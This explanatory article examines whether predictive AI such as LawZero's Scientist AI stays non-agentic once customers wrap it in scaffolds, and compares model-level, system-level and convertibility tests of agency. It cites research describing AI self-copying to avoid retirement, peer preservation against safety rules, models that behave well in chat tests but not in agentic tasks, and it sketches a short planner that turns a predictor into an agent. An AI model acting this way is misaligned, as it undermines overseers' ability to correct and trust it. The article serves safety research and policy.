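# Verifying That a Predictive AI Stays Non-Agentic When Customers Build on It

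## What a predictive AI is and how customers build on it

A predictive AI takes a question about the world and returns a probability or an answer. Meteorologists use such models to forecast rain, and banks use them to estimate whether a card payment is fraudulent. In the strict sense, a *predictor* is a predictive AI that its developer has not trained to bring about any outcome. For example, nothing in a rain predictor's training favoured rain over sunshine.

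*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic when it acts more directly in the world, pursues longer-term goals or operates with less human intervention. The paper places image classifiers and other systems that mainly predict near the bottom of that scale.

Researchers who worry about losing control of very capable AI tend to think the danger comes from agents. Some would build predictors instead. Others would restrict agents by law but not less agentic systems, which would in effect exempt predictors. Both approaches face a practical problem because customers reach a model through software, which can act on an answer as easily as it can show it to a person.

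### The Scientist AI

The most detailed plan for a general-purpose predictor comes from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They call the system Scientist AI, and LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is now trying to build it. In the 2025 version it has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what, and an inference machine takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X. ("Will this drug treat this disease?" is the sort of thing the designers have in mind.)

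The probability should approximate what statisticians call the Bayesian posterior. Every theory starts with some weight, and the weight falls exponentially with the length of the theory's description, so simple theories start ahead. The data then raise the weight of theories that explain them well. To answer a question, the system averages over all the theories:

P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(Y | X, theory)

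Nobody can compute that sum exactly for theories about the whole world, so a neural network approximates it. The averaging matters for safety. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but one gives an action an 80% chance of causing harm and the other gives it no chance. The average is 40%, whereas a network trained in the ordinary way may settle on the second theory and predict no risk.

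People write to persuade, sell or entertain, and a model that imitates their text may pick up these purposes along with the facts. The Scientist AI's designers would therefore attach a source to nearly every claim before training. For example, they would turn "The Sun revolves around the Earth" into the true statement that Ptolemy wrote this, and the model would separately estimate whether the claim itself is true.

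Calling such a system non-agentic relies on Bengio and colleagues' account of agency, which has three pillars: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, explains them with examples. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send email and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference between outcomes, all else being equal. A chess engine prefers winning to losing, whereas a classifier fitted to observed frequencies has no preference, although it acquires one of sorts if its designer artificially gives one class double weight. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

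Each pillar comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues claim that the dangers they describe need all three, so removing any one would deal with most routes to loss of control. Their design reduces two of them, affordances and goal-directedness, and lets the third, intelligence, grow. They admit that although a language model trained only to model human text has no goal, a user can put suitable code around it and use it in a goal-directed way.

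### A program that orders coffee

A simple example shows how ordinary code does this. A café chain buys coffee from three wholesalers and subscribes to a model that predicts delivery times, which the provider runs on its own servers. The chain's computer sends a short message, in a format the provider has fixed, asking how likely it is that 40 kg ordered today from wholesaler B will arrive by Friday. The model returns 0.83. This exchange is an API call (an application programming interface, or API, is the agreed format in which one program sends requests to another). If a manager reads the number and then decides what to order, the predictor has only given advice.

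The chain's programmer writes code that does the ordering for the manager. Every morning the program adds the previous day's deliveries to its records, reads the stock count and works out which cafés will run short. It makes one API call for each wholesaler, drops any whose predicted chance of delivering on time is below 90%, and places the order with the cheapest of the rest. The code is a *scaffold*, meaning ordinary software around a model that controls which queries the model gets and how its answers are used. The daily repetition is a *loop*.

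The model is unchanged and still receives a question and returns a number. But the whole system pursues a goal, keeping coffee in stock cheaply, for months without human intervention. The customer has supplied most of what the provider left out of the three pillars. The account with the wholesalers is an affordance, and the rule "cheapest supplier above 90%" is a preference between outcomes. The stock file is a memory that lasts from one day to the next, which Bengio and colleagues regard as necessary for pursuing a goal at all. The predictor contributes the intelligence, though only a little in this case.

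A coffee order is harmless, and a model that knows only about vans can't do much damage, whoever uses it. But the same program could use a predictor that can estimate the result of almost any action. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn their Scientist AI into an agent by building a system that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answer with outside code, and feeds the resulting observations back in. They note that a user might do this inadvertently, as the coffee programmer did when automating a chore.

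None of this is unique to Scientist AI. Chan and colleagues use *scaffolding* to mean any way of structuring calls to an AI system that helps it pursue goals, including added memory, tools and planning steps. Their example is AutoGPT, a program that took a high-level goal from its user and repeatedly had a language model produce reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and then an action. They point out that testing before release can't account for what users later build in this way. People disagree about whether "agent" is the right word for the model, the program or only the two together, and much regulation depends on the answer.

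### Predictor and Scaffold

LawZero's researchers made the split between model and code explicit in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). They define the Predictor as a stateless function, whose output depends on the current query and not on any record of earlier ones. The Scaffold is the procedure that calls the Predictor and any other tools, then produces what the outside world receives. The Predictor and Scaffold together make up the System. Any agency the System needs belongs in the Scaffold, whose code people can read.

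The paper notes that the System may be agentic even if the Predictor is not. Its example is a Scaffold that takes proposals from a separate, untrusted agent and uses the Predictor to check them for harm. The coffee program is simpler because it contains no second AI.

They also require that explicit, audited criteria govern every choice the Scaffold makes. This is reasonable for a provider scaffold, which the firm that owns the predictor writes and runs, because the provider can show the code to an auditor. A customer scaffold runs on somebody else's machines, so the provider sees the questions and answers but not the code that determines what the answers are used for. The customer can therefore write privately the part of the design that was meant to keep the agency in plain view.

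### Training that ignores consequences

The Predictor's own safety depends mostly on *consequence-invariant training*, which means that the developer never selects a model based on the effects its answers have on the world.

The coffee example shows what this rules out. Suppose the provider has two versions of the delivery model, equally accurate on last year's records, but one is slightly too pessimistic about wholesaler B's delivery times. Once that version is in use, the cafés' programs order elsewhere. B loses business and cancels a delivery route, so its deliveries do get slower. If the provider then compares the two versions on live accuracy, the pessimistic one scores better and the provider keeps it, which rewards a model for changing the world to fit its forecast. Over enough rounds, this kind of selection could produce a model that steers events to make its forecasts come true.

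Bengio and colleagues forbid favouring a model because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of releasing its answers. The ban applies at each point where such a preference could enter: the training objective, the rule for updating the model, and the rule for choosing among saved versions. The developer picks versions by their scores on a fixed body of data. If the slower deliveries later appear in the records, the developer may include them as ordinary observations in the data for a later training run.

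Predicting consequences is still allowed. The 2026 design even requires the Predictor to answer questions of the form "if this forecast goes out, what happens next?" because a forecaster that ignores its own influence will sometimes be wrong. The restriction applies to choosing models based on those consequences.

The paper also has a mathematical version. It considers any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every coin still to be tossed. Training should treat a model and its relabelled counterpart alike. In a toy example, a number moves up or down one step at a time, and the Predictor's published forecast sets the odds of the next step, somewhere between one quarter and three quarters. A model steering the number toward 10 could forecast *up* whenever it was below 10 and *down* whenever it was above,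 and those forecasts would make the predicted moves more likely. A model that respects the mirror symmetry of the set-up can't do this, because if it pushes the number up at +5, it must push it down equally hard at −5.

It doesn't exclude a model that pulls the number towards zero from both sides, because zero is its own mirror image. The mathematical requirement is also, by the authors' own admission, "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior". To confirm it, an inspector would presumably need the training code and records, not just an account for sending questions.

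### What the 2026 argument covers

The paper's central theorem concerns a harmful event H, chosen by the designers. H might be the system copying itself to an outside server. A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set amount over answering nothing, even with a guardrail in place (a check that withholds an answer when its release looks too risky). The theorem then says:

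probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous models among randomly initialized ones with about the same training error. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many wrong answers that all err in the same direction. In their example, a Predictor vets a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would take 100 false "safe" verdicts per user, or 10,000 in total. If one model in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. That number is only illustrative. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. They think C is also small because the training is consequence-invariant.

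The argument is conditional and fairly narrow. It deals with goals that arise inside the Predictor. It does not cover honest mistakes, hostile queries, deployments in which several Predictors interact, deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor, or the safety of agentic scaffolds built on top of it. The abstract ends with the caveat that the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), repeats these limits for a general audience and adds that LawZero is currently researching agentic extensions.

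The system is not finished. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, and the 2026 paper gives requirements but no completed algorithm for the step that attaches sources to claims.

### Hidden goals and customers' goals

Two dangers are easy to confuse. The first is a hidden goal, where training leaves the model with a preference that nobody specified, and this preference biases its answers. The second is a goal supplied by a customer, whose program uses the model's answers to pursue it, even though the answers themselves may be completely honest.

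Progress on hidden goals in the AI does little about the goals customers bring to it, and could make those somewhat more dangerous. A plan based on accurate forecasts is more likely to work, so a malicious customer gains more from an honest predictor than from a dishonest one. Signs of a hidden goal would also be in the training process and the model's weights, which the provider holds, whereas a customer's goal is in the customer's own software, which the customer can rewrite overnight.

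Consequence-invariant training is meant to address only hidden goals. The guardrail has a broader purpose. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed that a second copy of the Scientist AI should screen questions and answers for misuse. They didn't think that would be enough, and also called for legislation and international treaties. Fornasiere and colleagues also accept that someone could misuse the system, and conclude that access to it will need to be restricted and regulated.

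### Who would restrict agents and permit predictors

The best-known proposal for a ban appeared in *Science*. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that developers should not have permission to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", and that governments should tightly control the resources for building them. Their reason is that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and to resist human control, and that testing is unlikely to expose it. Cohen and colleagues also want mandatory reporting. The danger in view is mainly the hidden goal. Predictors get their permission by omission: the ban names one class of system, and a model that only estimates probabilities falls outside it. (Bengio and Michael Cohen are authors of this article and of both Scientist AI papers, so the ban and the alternative come partly from the same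 people.)

Whom the ban covers depends on what *build* means. If it means training a model, the ban applies only to the provider, not to a customer who wraps a permitted predictor in a loop. If it also includes assembling a planner out of parts, that customer may be breaking the law, and someone has to check whether they are.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre instead draws the line at systems that are highly intelligent, highly general and highly autonomous all at once. His rule is that nobody should build such a system until its security is guaranteed. He favors "Tool AI", systems that stay under human control and don't combine all three properties at a high level. A very capable general predictor could qualify because it is low in autonomy, but a customer can add autonomy with a few dozen lines of code. Aguirre's main fear is that uncontrolled AI will replace people, so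 his rule, too, is aimed first at systems with goals of their own, though its wording could also cover a system that a customer assembles.

The draft international agreement that Scher and colleagues published in 2025 would cap the computing power used to train new models and stop research that leads towards superintelligence, while keeping today's applications available. This is a blunt way to address both dangers, because a model that is never trained can neither hide a goal of its own nor pursue a customer's goal. The agreement offers a predictor's provider less than the other two proposals do, because the cap would also apply to a Scientist AI as large as a forbidden agent, and being non-agentic would not by itself exempt it.

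*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) endorses the case against long-term planning agents and proposes regulating agents based on the extent of their autonomous operations. Such a rule would measure what a system does once it is running, so it could cover the coffee program even if the model inside it is harmless. Regulators could then address goals set by customers as well as hidden ones.

None of these proposals is law, and as of October 2026 no government appears to have a rule in force that restricts agentic AI but exempts predictors because they are not agents. The conditions for such an exemption, and the powers of any inspector checking them, are therefore still undecided.

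## Whether agency belongs to the model or to the whole system

A law that restricts agents and exempts predictors needs a rule for telling them apart. A *model-level definition* is based only on the properties of the trained model, so the delivery predictor in the coffee example stays non-agentic whatever the café chain builds around it. A *system-level definition* is based on what the model, scaffold, tools and user do together, so under it the café chain owns an agent. The ordinary meaning of "agent" doesn't settle which definition to use. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the word's use in AI back to 1973 and quotes a 1999 textbook in which the lack of a universally accepted definition was already a complaint.

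### Three tests

Under the *model-level test*, a model is agentic if anyone trained or selected it for the outcomes that its own outputs cause. A medical predictor trained on records of which patients recovered can still be non-agentic, because its outputs had no effect on those patients. Reinforcement learning makes a model agentic because it rewards the model according to the results of its actions. Choosing between two delivery predictors by their live accuracy after the cafés have started acting on the forecasts also makes the chosen predictor agentic.

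Under the *system-level test*, the thing to judge is the configured whole, and it is agentic if it pursues a goal over repeated steps. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, divide the whole into four parts:

S = (M, H, E, U)

M is the model. H is the *harness*, which is roughly the scaffold, although Zhu and Cai also include password handling and the controls on the user's screen. E is the environment, which covers the state the system can observe, the actions it can take and their consequences. U is the user or institution that sets the objective and delegates the authority to pursue it. For the coffee program, M is the delivery predictor, H is the ordering code, E is the wholesalers and stockrooms, and U is the café chain. Changing any one of the four produces a different system, which may need a different verdict.

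"Pursues a goal" is still vague, and published checklists define it differently. Bent requires that a system change its environment measurably, plan over several steps towards goals that adapt to circumstances, and keep track of the environment between interactions. A stateless predictor on its own doesn't meet these requirements. The coffee program arguably doesn't either, because its target never changes and it plans one morning at a time. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, use six properties from Bommarito and colleagues. A goal, perception and action give a system minimal agency, while iteration, adaptation and a defined stopping condition make it fully agentic. The coffee program has all of these except a stopping condition, so it doesn't count as fully agentic. A safety rule shouldn't rate a program as less agentic for lacking a stopping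 condition, since a program that never stops is more worrying than one that does.

A law meant to cover goals supplied by customers would need a lower threshold for agency. It might define a system as agentic if the system repeatedly observes and acts on its surroundings, and its actions change with its observations in a way that tends to produce a particular result.

Under the *convertibility test*, what counts is how little work it would take to make the model the core of an agent. Bengio and colleagues described such a conversion informally in 2025, but a rule would have to fix a goal, a standard of success and a measure of work. One could then define

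C(M) = the least work needed to write a scaffold that, with M inside it, reaches goal G with probability at least p

and treat M as agentic when C(M) is below some limit, such as one programmer's afternoon. The same scaffold must also do much worse with a dummy model in M's place, or else the model takes the blame for its scaffold. (A timer that orders 40 kg every Monday would keep the cafés fairly well stocked with no AI at all.) One cheap scaffold is enough to prove that C(M) is low. Proving that it is high would mean ruling out every scaffold that anyone might write, and no tester can do that.

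### Four hard cases

The table covers cases that are harder to classify than a robot trained by trial and error to fetch things, which is clearly an agent, or a thermometer, which clearly isn't. The verdicts are based on the lower bar for the system-level test and on the assumption that the developer trained the model on fixed records and chose among versions by their accuracy on those records.

| Case | Model-level test | System-level test | Convertibility test |
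|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier grades chess moves, and a program plays the move with the top grade | Not agentic | Agentic: the whole plays to win, move after move | Agentic, but only at chess; a few lines of code are enough |
| A forecaster's output triggers trades | Not agentic | Agentic if the trading continues towards a target | Agentic: a short program and a brokerage account are enough |
| A guardrail vetoes another system's actions | Not agentic | Agentic together with the other system; debatable alone | Agentic: the customer changes the question from harm to some other result |
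| A person carries out every answer by hand | Not agentic | Agentic if the person always complies; otherwise the person is the agent | Agentic, with no code at all, but slow |

All four models pass the model-level test and fail the convertibility test. Only the system-level result depends on how someone has set up the system.

The chess case comes from an objection to the Scientist AI designers' contrast between chess engines and classifiers. Critics pointed out that a developer could train an AI only to classify chess moves by quality, and the same AI would play chess once somebody relabeled its classifications as "moves". Relabeling changes nothing inside the AI, yet it seems to turn the AI into an agent. The 2025 paper's wording gives the critics some support, because Bengio and colleagues describe a neural network that instantly proposes a chess move as following a policy, with a form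 of implicit planning. A good enough classifier would rank the same moves highest.

LawZero could reply that the two models respond differently to how their outputs are used. Suppose the program's owner reverses the rule and plays the *worst*-graded move. An honest classifier goes on grading as before, and the program soon loses. A model with a preference for winning, if it knew about the reversal, would give its best moves terrible grades. This fits the account of honesty in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper, in which the prior, the model class and the data fix a Predictor's outputs, and no preference about what the answers will cause influences them. Bengio and colleagues concede the rest of the objection by allowing that a System can be agentic when its Predictor isn't.

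The reply defends the model well, but an opponent faces the same moves either way. It also does not address where the grades came from. If the developer copied them from an engine that had learned by winning games, the classifier passes the model-level test as worded and still inherits much of the engine's play. An inspector would therefore have to trace the grades to their source.

Reversing the rule works less neatly for the trading case, because an honest price forecast *should* change when people are going to trade on it. Suppose that publishing a 90% chance of a rise produces enough buying to make 90% correct, while publishing a 20% chance produces enough selling to make 20% correct. Bengio and colleagues, who use a price forecast as their own illustration, give this condition for a coherent release:

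q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

Here y is the event, x is the context, and "do" means that somebody sends the number out. The released number q must equal the Predictor's estimate given that q is released. In the example both 0.9 and 0.2 satisfy this condition, so there is no reason of accuracy to prefer either, yet whoever chooses between them decides whether the price will probably rise. The 2026 design leaves the choice to the Scaffold, under explicit and audited criteria such as a lower predicted risk of harm. The model can therefore pass the model-level test while a few lines of the provider's own code determine the outcome. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested that the AI could forecast as if it didn't exist or had no effect on the world. That removes the choice, but the forecast may turn out wrong once people act on it.

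Customers can also select models themselves. A trading firm that tries ten forecasters and keeps the most profitable one is choosing a model for the effects of its answers, after the provider has finished its inspection. Choosing one model out of ten is weak selection compared with the huge number of adjustments made in training. But a firm that obtained the weights and trained the model further, using its own profits as the training signal, would be training it on the effects of its answers, which the provider had promised not to do.

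A guardrail can only block proposals, but a veto is also an action. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on safety assurance, gives the example of an agentic scaffold that proposes deploying a software patch while the Scientist AI Predictor forecasts the likely consequences. Blocking the patch leaves the old flaw open, and a guardrail that vetoes nine proposals out of ten has more or less chosen the tenth. Bengio and colleagues accept much of this. They call the guardrailed Predictor intentionally consequence-sensitive, and they warn that their comparison assumes withholding an answer is the cautious option, which isn't always true.

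Whether the guardrail is an agent depends on where one draws the boundary of the system S. If S includes the scaffold that proposes patches, it is clearly agentic. If the scaffold is instead part of the environment E, S contains only a predictor and a threshold, which repeatedly act to keep some harm unlikely. That meets the lower bar for agency, but a thermostat meets it too. In either case, a customer can easily convert the guardrail into a goal-seeking agent by replacing "will this cause harm?" with "will this win the contract?" and letting through the proposals with the highest probability.

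Any rule that treats human involvement as a safeguard has trouble with the person who carries out answers by hand. A manager who types in whatever order the numbers imply, every morning for a year, is doing a job that about ten lines of code could do. If she sometimes overrules the program because she knows that wholesaler B's driver is ill, she is making some of the decisions herself. Zhu and Cai distinguish the delegator U from an operator, who approves or monitors actions through the harness. They warn against treating every human intervention as evidence that a system isn't agentic, or a takeover button as proof that somebody is in control. Bengio and colleagues also note that an AI confined to an isolated computer still has some affordances through the people who operate it. How often the manager departs from the answers would help to show whether she is exercising judgment or only carrying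 them out, but the provider can't see this because it receives the same questions either way.

### The argument for judging the model

Supporters of the model-level test can argue as follows:

1. Hidden goals mostly come from training or selecting models for outcomes.
2. The developer's records show whether anyone did this.
3. The model stays the same wherever it runs.
4. So an inspector who checks the developer once can protect every customer from hidden goals.

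Hidden goals may come from imitating human writing as well as from selection for outcomes, and Bengio and colleagues do not start their Predictor from a pretrained language model. *AI Safety* suggests imitation as an explanation for "peer preservation", in which an AI breaks safety rules to protect other AIs even though this does not serve the user's goal. A model could therefore pass the model-level test and still have a goal that its developer never rewarded.

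The claim about where goals come from is easier to defend as a claim about probability. At one extreme, a developer trains an AI to raise a company's share price, with the AI taking many actions a second for years. If the training works at all, it will almost certainly produce an agent. At the other extreme, a developer fits probabilities to fixed records, and nothing in the process favours outputs for the effects they have. An agent could still arise by accident, but that seems much less likely. However, agency is useful for many tasks, so a developer who avoids it may need a larger model and more computing power to reach the same ability, and it is unclear how much of the risk the extra scale would bring back.

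Somebody has to keep the records honestly and show that they belong to the model on sale. The records also need to cover more than the training code, because an inspector who took the data as given would miss some deliberate attacks. Bengio and colleagues note that someone could engineer the prior or the choice of data so that even a perfectly honest predictor steered events towards harm. They think this would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident, but they leave such attacks outside their analysis.

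The model's weights stay the same everywhere until the provider releases a new version, but it is more doubtful that its conduct carries over from one setting to another. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticize a common safety test in which researchers describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. Drawing conclusions about agents from the answers requires an assumption they call *scaffold-generalization*, which is that the model's responses to the descriptions carry over to its behaviour in real situations when a scaffold surrounds it.

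They illustrate the problem with an AI that is about to be replaced by a newer version. In the questionnaire, the model reads a short paragraph stating that its developer will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then answers whether it will. A scaffolded model at the same company would receive much messier input. Their mock-up includes messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy, gossip about a rival laboratory and a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade. Nothing in it states that the upgrade concerns the model or that the model could copy itself, so the model would have to work out both.

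Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify four differences between a model answering a questionnaire and a model acting as an agent. An agent's inputs are longer and come from many sources. Its outputs are commands and tool calls, whereas a questionnaire usually offers a few options. An agent also acts repeatedly and gets feedback, so a harmful plan may consist of steps that look harmless individually. Finally, the scaffold changes how the model processes information by prompting it to plan and giving it a memory.

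Some of the evidence Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young collect concerns ability, and some concerns safety. Yao and colleagues found that a simple scaffold raised a model's success at the number puzzle Game of 24 from about 7% to as much as 74%. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry out the same requests inside an agent scaffold, without any trick to get round their training. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave standard safety training to a misaligned model, which then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their conceptual case and this evidence are both preliminary, and that whether scaffold-generalization is true remains an open empirical question.

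Their criticism applies more strongly to some versions of the model-level test than to others. It applies in full if the inspector interviews the model or gives it hypothetical dilemmas, but an inspector who reads training records isn't relying on the model's account of itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young restrict their argument to tests of behaviour and expect that their main points won't transfer to assessments of a model's internals. A predictor that returns only probabilities also has no habit of refusing requests, so a scaffold can't undo one. It could still be less accurate on questions written by a program than on questions written by people, since language models often change their answers when the wording changes slightly.

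A thorough check at the developer can make hidden goals less likely for every customer at once, which is useful when there are a few developers and perhaps thousands of customers. But the four steps don't cover the goals that customers bring, so the argument doesn't support a general certificate of safety.

### The argument for judging the system

The case for the system-level test starts from the claim that effects depend on the whole system, and recent benchmark results support this rather well. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions, so the AI has to explore, work out the rules and the aim, and then plan a solution. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published results for OpenAI's new model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% under a second harness, the Provider Adapter.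 *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports both figures and adds that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch.

The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can carry from one step to the next. Under the Standard harness, it can carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the state of the model's reasoning between steps, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, a Japanese news report. The harness may not explain the whole gap between the two scores. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the 62.7% came at the maximum reasoning setting, and the other run may have used a different one.

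An earlier comparison gave a similar result. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI then ran Sol itself with two settings changed, so that the system kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of cutting it off. The score rose to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objected to harnesses built specially for the benchmark but accepted general settings open to every API user. An ordinary customer could therefore have made the same change.

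These results show that a harness can greatly change how well a system reaches a goal. Both of Astra's harnesses ran it in a loop on a task with a winning condition, so the results don't show that a harness can supply a goal to a model that has none. Astra is also a general-purpose model that OpenAI sells for use in agents, not a predictor in the strict sense. The coffee program, though simple, is better evidence that a harness can supply a goal, because its predictor has no preference about coffee and the system still keeps the cafés supplied.

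The next step in the argument is that a rule should apply to whatever produces the effects. This has some appeal, since people outside the café chain don't care what the training records look like if the program is emptying the wrong warehouse. Applied literally, though, the rule would cover a huge number of harmless systems. Under the lower bar, a bank's program for blocking suspicious card payments and a thermostat would both be agents. A regulator would have to add some measure of risk.

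Liu and colleagues offer one such measure, with twelve dimensions that a user scores as low, medium or high. They include how much the system can do without supervision, how far damage could spread, and whether anyone can undo its actions. A single "high" puts the system in the top risk tier. The coffee program is in that tier because it places orders without real-time oversight and has full authority to carry out transactions. None of the twelve dimensions measures the capability of the underlying model, which is the main reason to worry about a customer's loop. Replacing the delivery predictor with one that could forecast almost anything would not by itself change any of the scores.

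Finally, the argument requires that someone can identify the whole system and inspect it. Reasonable people can draw the system's boundary in different places, as the guardrail example showed. Even with an agreed boundary, H runs on the customer's machines, and the objective U has in mind may not appear in any file. Inspection methods are also immature. Zhu and Cai distinguish three ways a system can improve: it can choose better actions, it can reach more tools, and people can become better at authorizing, checking and reversing what it does. In the systems they reviewed, researchers often documented the first two kinds of improvement more directly than the third, which an inspector would depend on.

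An inspector could apply the convertibility test to the model before any customer has written code, but a Scientist AI that worked as intended would probably fail it. C(M) tends to fall as M becomes more capable and more general. The delivery predictor is easy to convert only into something that orders goods, while a predictor that can estimate the result of almost any action is easy to convert into an agent for almost any purpose. An exemption based on this test would therefore mostly cover predictors too narrow to need it.

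A regime meant to address hidden goals and customers' goals will probably need both model-level and system-level tests. *AI Safety* treats Scientist AI and system-level assurance as complementary in much this way. The Predictor's design is supposed to make its forecasts trustworthy, while independent verification and operational controls cover the rest of the system.

### What an inspector would have to look at

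For the model-level test, the inspector reads the developer's training code and records, looking for any point where a preference for outcomes could have entered. She checks which weights the training started from and traces the data and labels back to their sources. She also has to confirm that the records belong to the model on sale, and repeat at least part of this work for each new version. Experiments can help a little. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors among models with about the same training error. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

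For the system-level test, the inspector has to visit each customer and get the scaffold's code, the accounts and permissions it holds, whatever it stores between steps, a log of its actions, and some evidence of what its owner wanted. If a person decides whether to act on the model's answers, she also needs to know how often that person disagrees with them. Liu and colleagues tell users to reassess a system whenever its capabilities, tools or deployment context change, but they designed their checklist for organizations assessing agents that they built themselves and can inspect. An outside inspector can get the code and learn of changes only if the customer volunteers this information or is legally required to disclose it.

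In the convertibility test, the inspector takes the model, a fixed budget and a list of goals, and tries to write scaffolds that reach those goals. She then repeats each trial with a dummy model in place of the real one. This could be expensive, since Astra's run under the Standard harness alone cost ARC Prize about $26,000. The result also depends on which scaffolds she tries, and it goes out of date as people write better ones. An inspector who tested Sol in July with the official harness would have recorded 7.8%, although by OpenAI's measurement a customer could get 38.3% by changing two settings.

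## How a program can turn predictions into decisions

An inspector who ran the convertibility test would probably begin with the simplest planner there is, which takes about a dozen lines of code. The program needs a goal G that fits into a question, such as "no café runs out of coffee this month", and a description s of the current situation. It then works through five steps:

1. List the actions open to it.
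2. Ask the predictor, for each action, how likely G is if the program takes it.
3. Take the action with the highest probability.
4. Observe the result and add it to s.
5. Stop if G has happened or time has run out. Otherwise return to step 1.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to one rule:

a* = argmax over a of Q(G | s, do(a))

Q is the predictor's probability, do(a) means that the program carries out action a, and "argmax over a" picks the action with the highest number. Suppose the café chain's program can order from wholesaler A, B or C, or wait a day, and the predictor returns 0.91, 0.83, 0.88 and 0.62 for these options. The program orders from A. It favors full stockrooms because the programmer told it to pick the highest number. If the programmer changed "highest" to "lowest", the same four predictions would lead the program to wait a day, the option most likely to leave the cafés short of stock.

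Most customers care about more than one outcome. They can put a value U(o) on each outcome o, such as the profit it brings, and have the program pick the action with the best average:

a* = argmax over a of Σ U(o) × Q(o | s, do(a))

This takes more questions, but they are the same kind of question.

### How many questions a plan takes

With 10 candidate actions and 50 steps, the basic planner makes 10 × 50 = 500 queries. It plans one step ahead because it compares only the actions available at the current step.

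A planner that looks two steps ahead first asks what situation each of the 10 actions would lead to. It then tries 10 follow-up actions in each of those situations, which takes another 100 questions. That makes 110 per step and 5,500 over 50 steps. Looking three steps ahead takes 1,110 per step, or 55,500 in all. In general, k candidates, n steps and a lookahead of d steps take

n × (k + k² + … + k^d)

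questions. This assumes that each action leads to one predictable situation. If each could lead to three, the two-step planner would need 30 questions for their probabilities and 300 for the follow-ups, which comes to 16,500 over the 50 steps. (A cap on queries would therefore stop a deep planner long before a shallow one.)

The program does not always need to look beyond its next action, even when G lies far in the future. The question "How likely is it that no café runs out this month if I order from A today?" already covers the whole month. But the answer depends on what the program does on later days. If the question assumes that the program will do nothing more, actions that only help with a follow-up look worse than they are. If it assumes that the program will go on choosing in the same way, the predictor has to forecast the effect of its own later answers, which is harder, although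 a very good predictor might manage it.

### Doing and seeing

The "do" in the rule matters because what usually happens when people do *a* can be very different from what would happen if the program did *a*. The two can differ because people have reasons for what they do.

Take a hospital with 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill. Treatment helps everybody. Among severe patients, 50% recover with it and 30% without, and among mild patients 90% recover with it and 80% without. The doctors treat 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones, so the hospital's records look like this:

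| | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 450 | 225 | 50 | 15 |
| Mild | 50 | 45 | 450 | 360 |
| All | 500 | 270 (54%) | 500 | 375 (75%) |

A model that has learned only correlations would predict a recovery rate of 0.54 for treated patients and 0.75 for untreated ones. A planner using those rates would treat nobody, and 550 patients would recover, fewer than the 645 who recover when the doctors decide whom to treat. Treating everybody would lead to 700 recoveries. The planner therefore needs the recovery rates for treating everybody, 0.70, and for treating nobody, 0.55, which favor treatment.

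The two calculations use the same recovery rates with different weights. If z stands for how ill the patient is, then

P(recovery | treated) = Σ P(recovery | treated, z) × P(z | treated)

P(recovery | do(treat)) = Σ P(recovery | treated, z) × P(z)

In the upper line the weights are 0.9 for severe and 0.1 for mild, because most treated patients have severe cases. In the lower line they are 0.5 and 0.5, because deciding to treat everyone doesn't change how severe anyone's case is.

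Bengio and colleagues require their Predictor to make the same distinction. Adding "do" to a question may change the Predictor's estimates of the future but must not change its estimates of the past. In the hospital example, being told that a doctor treated someone raises the probability that the person was severely ill from 50% to 90%, but do(treat) must leave it at 50%. They suggest teaching this with do-notation statements drawn from causal diagrams, and with small staged situations in which releasing a forecast changes the result.

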